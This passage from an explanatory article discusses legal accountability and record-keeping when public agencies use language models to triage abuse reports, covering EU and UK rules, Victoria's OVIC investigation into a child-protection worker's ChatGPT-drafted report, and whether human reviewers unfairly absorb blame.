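These duties don't apply yet. The EU had set them to start on 2 August 2026 but then postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and that the delay covers law enforcement systems. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay applies to the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain all the duties described above. Systems that public authorities already use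 may have longer, because the 2024 Act gave them until August 2030.

A vendor could face claims sooner under a separate EU directive, which treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for deaths and injuries that a defect causes. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A family would still have to show that the model was defective, which could be difficult if the model missed no more cases than the vendor had promised.

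### The rules in the UK

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's. The closest rules are in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. They cover decisions made without meaningful human involvement that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and have a human reconsider it if they ask. Stricter limits apply to decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health information. Police have their own version of these rules, with some exceptions to protect investigations.

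Closing the neighbour's log without reading it looks like a decision of this kind, but the force could argue that the log was about noise and that the software decided nothing about the woman. Even if she had these rights, they would have done little for her, because she couldn't contest a decision about a call she didn't make and a log she had never heard of. The rules work much better for someone who knows that an agency has refused them something.

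Equality law gives agencies a duty that applies even if nobody complains. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that a force had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because it hadn't properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex. The ruling wasn't about a missed case, but by analogy, a force that uses a language model for triage should compare the model's errors between groups before relying on it, and shouldn't rely on the vendor's word alone.

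In 2023, chief constables endorsed the National Police Chiefs' Council's covenant on AI, which commits forces to being transparent, explaining their systems and taking responsibility for the results. The covenant isn't legally binding, so a family can't sue a force for breaking it, but a coroner could still ask why the force broke it.

### A child-protection worker and ChatGPT

The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), the privacy regulator in Victoria, Australia, has investigated a social-service record written with the help of a language model. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (OVIC, 2024) describes the case.

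The case involved a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences, though not against the child. A worker used ChatGPT to help write a report for the court that would decide on the child's care. The report noted that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. Later, it cited the same doll as one of the parents' strengths, because they had provided "age-appropriate toys". The team manager approved the report. A departmental lawyer noticed the odd language on the day of a hearing about a week later, and the department replaced the report. The mistake didn't change any decision about the child.

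The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal information. OVIC concluded that the worker probably had, partly because names appeared throughout the passages that looked machine-written. Neither OVIC nor the department could check, because the department's logs recorded who had opened the ChatGPT website but not what they typed or what ChatGPT replied.

The same gap prevented the department from measuring the wider problem. It reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100. Reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a bad passage came from ChatGPT or from poor social work. Nearly 900 of the department's roughly 7,000 employees had opened the ChatGPT website in six months. The department emailed them to ask how they used such tools, and ten replied.

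OVIC found that the department, not the worker, had broken the privacy rules. The department had relied on general policies and training, given ordinary staff no guidance on tools like ChatGPT, and done nothing to restrict access. OVIC ordered it to ban child protection staff from using such tools and to block a list of them until 5 November 2026. OVIC's *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) still recommends that public bodies limit what they enter into public AI tools.

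The worker used a public chatbot to draft a document, not to triage cases. But the doll error could also happen in triage if a model mistook a sign of danger for a sign of good care. The error was discovered because the report contradicted itself and a lawyer read it closely. If a model wrongly labelled an unread log "no evidence", nobody would have the same chance to notice.

### Records an inquiry would need

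An agency can avoid Victoria's problem by saving what went into the model and what came out. In the invented case, an inquiry would need these records:

| Record | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings, such as temperature | Had a recent update changed how the model read such logs? |
| The full prompt | Did it ask the model to look for indirect signs of abuse? |
| The exact text the model received | Had redaction or splitting removed anything? |
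| Every run's label and the evidence it quoted | Did any run pick up on the woman nobody had seen? |
| The voting rule and threshold, and who approved them | Who decided that one "strong" vote wasn't enough? |
| What staff saw on their screens | Did the log look as if someone had checked it? |
| Who opened the log, when, and what they did | Did anyone look? |
| Results of earlier checks on unflagged logs | Did managers know how often the model missed cases? |

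The inquiry could also run the log through the same model again, with the same settings. Suppose that 1,000 new runs return "none" 60% of the time, "weak" 20% and "strong" 20%. The five-run vote would then produce "no evidence" about 60% of the time, and nearly always "uncertain" otherwise. If staff read uncertain logs, the woman's log had about a 40% chance of reaching a person, and it went unread by chance. That result would give the inquiry much more reason to question the voting rule than the single label would. This test requires the agency to have kept the model, which it may not be able to do if the vendor runs it online and retires old versions.

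Storing the model's replies would take little space. Relins and Birks produced 77,000 labels from three months of logs. At a generous one kilobyte per reply, that is 77 megabytes, about as much as a few minutes of video. Privacy is a more serious concern, because the records would include sensitive details about people who were never in danger. An agency can address much of this concern by restricting access and setting a deletion date.

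The deletion date shouldn't come too soon. The EU's AI Act will require agencies to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but very few cases would start and finish in that time. The Audiencia Nacional ruled nearly four years after the killing in Seville. In the UK, a family normally has a year to bring a human rights claim, and a court can allow longer.

UK data protection law requires police to log when someone consults a record in an automated system and, where possible, who consulted it. It doesn't specifically require them to keep a record of each model run or the prompt. An empty access log for the neighbour's call is good evidence that nobody looked at it, if the system logged every visit. An entry is weaker evidence that someone read the record, since they could have opened it for only four seconds.

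### Whether the human in the loop takes the blame

Agencies often promise that a person will make the final decision. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied accidents involving automated systems, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this person can be blamed for a system they barely controlled. She compared the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the operator similarly shields the technology and the organisation behind it from blame.

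Triage could easily work like this. In the earlier example, one worker had three minutes for each of 140 flags. If that worker wrongly dismisses the 90th flag, their name will be on the decision, while the manager who assigned the flags may not appear in the record. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, argued in 2022 that people are often unable to correct an algorithm's mistakes, so a rule requiring human oversight can make a flawed tool look safe and shift responsibility onto frontline staff.

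But removing the person would be worse. Hotline staff in Allegheny County seem to have caught many scores that were far too low, and a lawyer caught the doll error in Victoria. Legal findings also haven't fallen mainly on individuals. The Spanish court made the Interior Ministry pay, and OVIC found against the department. Article 2 claims also concern the conduct of the state as a whole, so a government can't escape liability by blaming one careless officer.

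That reply is right about who pays compensation, but not always about who takes the blame. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez argue that officers in the Seville case couldn't use the algorithm as an excuse, because they could and should have raised the rating. Yet Spanish officers rarely raised a rating, as described earlier. When almost nobody overrides a system, the officers in one case probably didn't fail to do so out of carelessness. Whatever a court decides about compensation, an employer can also discipline a worker, and newspapers can name them.

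A fairer test is whether the worker had a real chance to get it right. That requires time to read the record, access to the information that contradicted the model's label, and the authority to override the label without being penalised. If a worker had all three and ignored a clear warning, it is reasonable to hold them responsible. If any of these was missing, responsibility belongs with whoever set the workload or designed the process.

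By that test, the operator in the invented case is partly responsible, because they heard the remark about the throat and left it out. But the managers knew, or should have known, that operators summarise calls in a hurry, and still decided that nobody would read the result.
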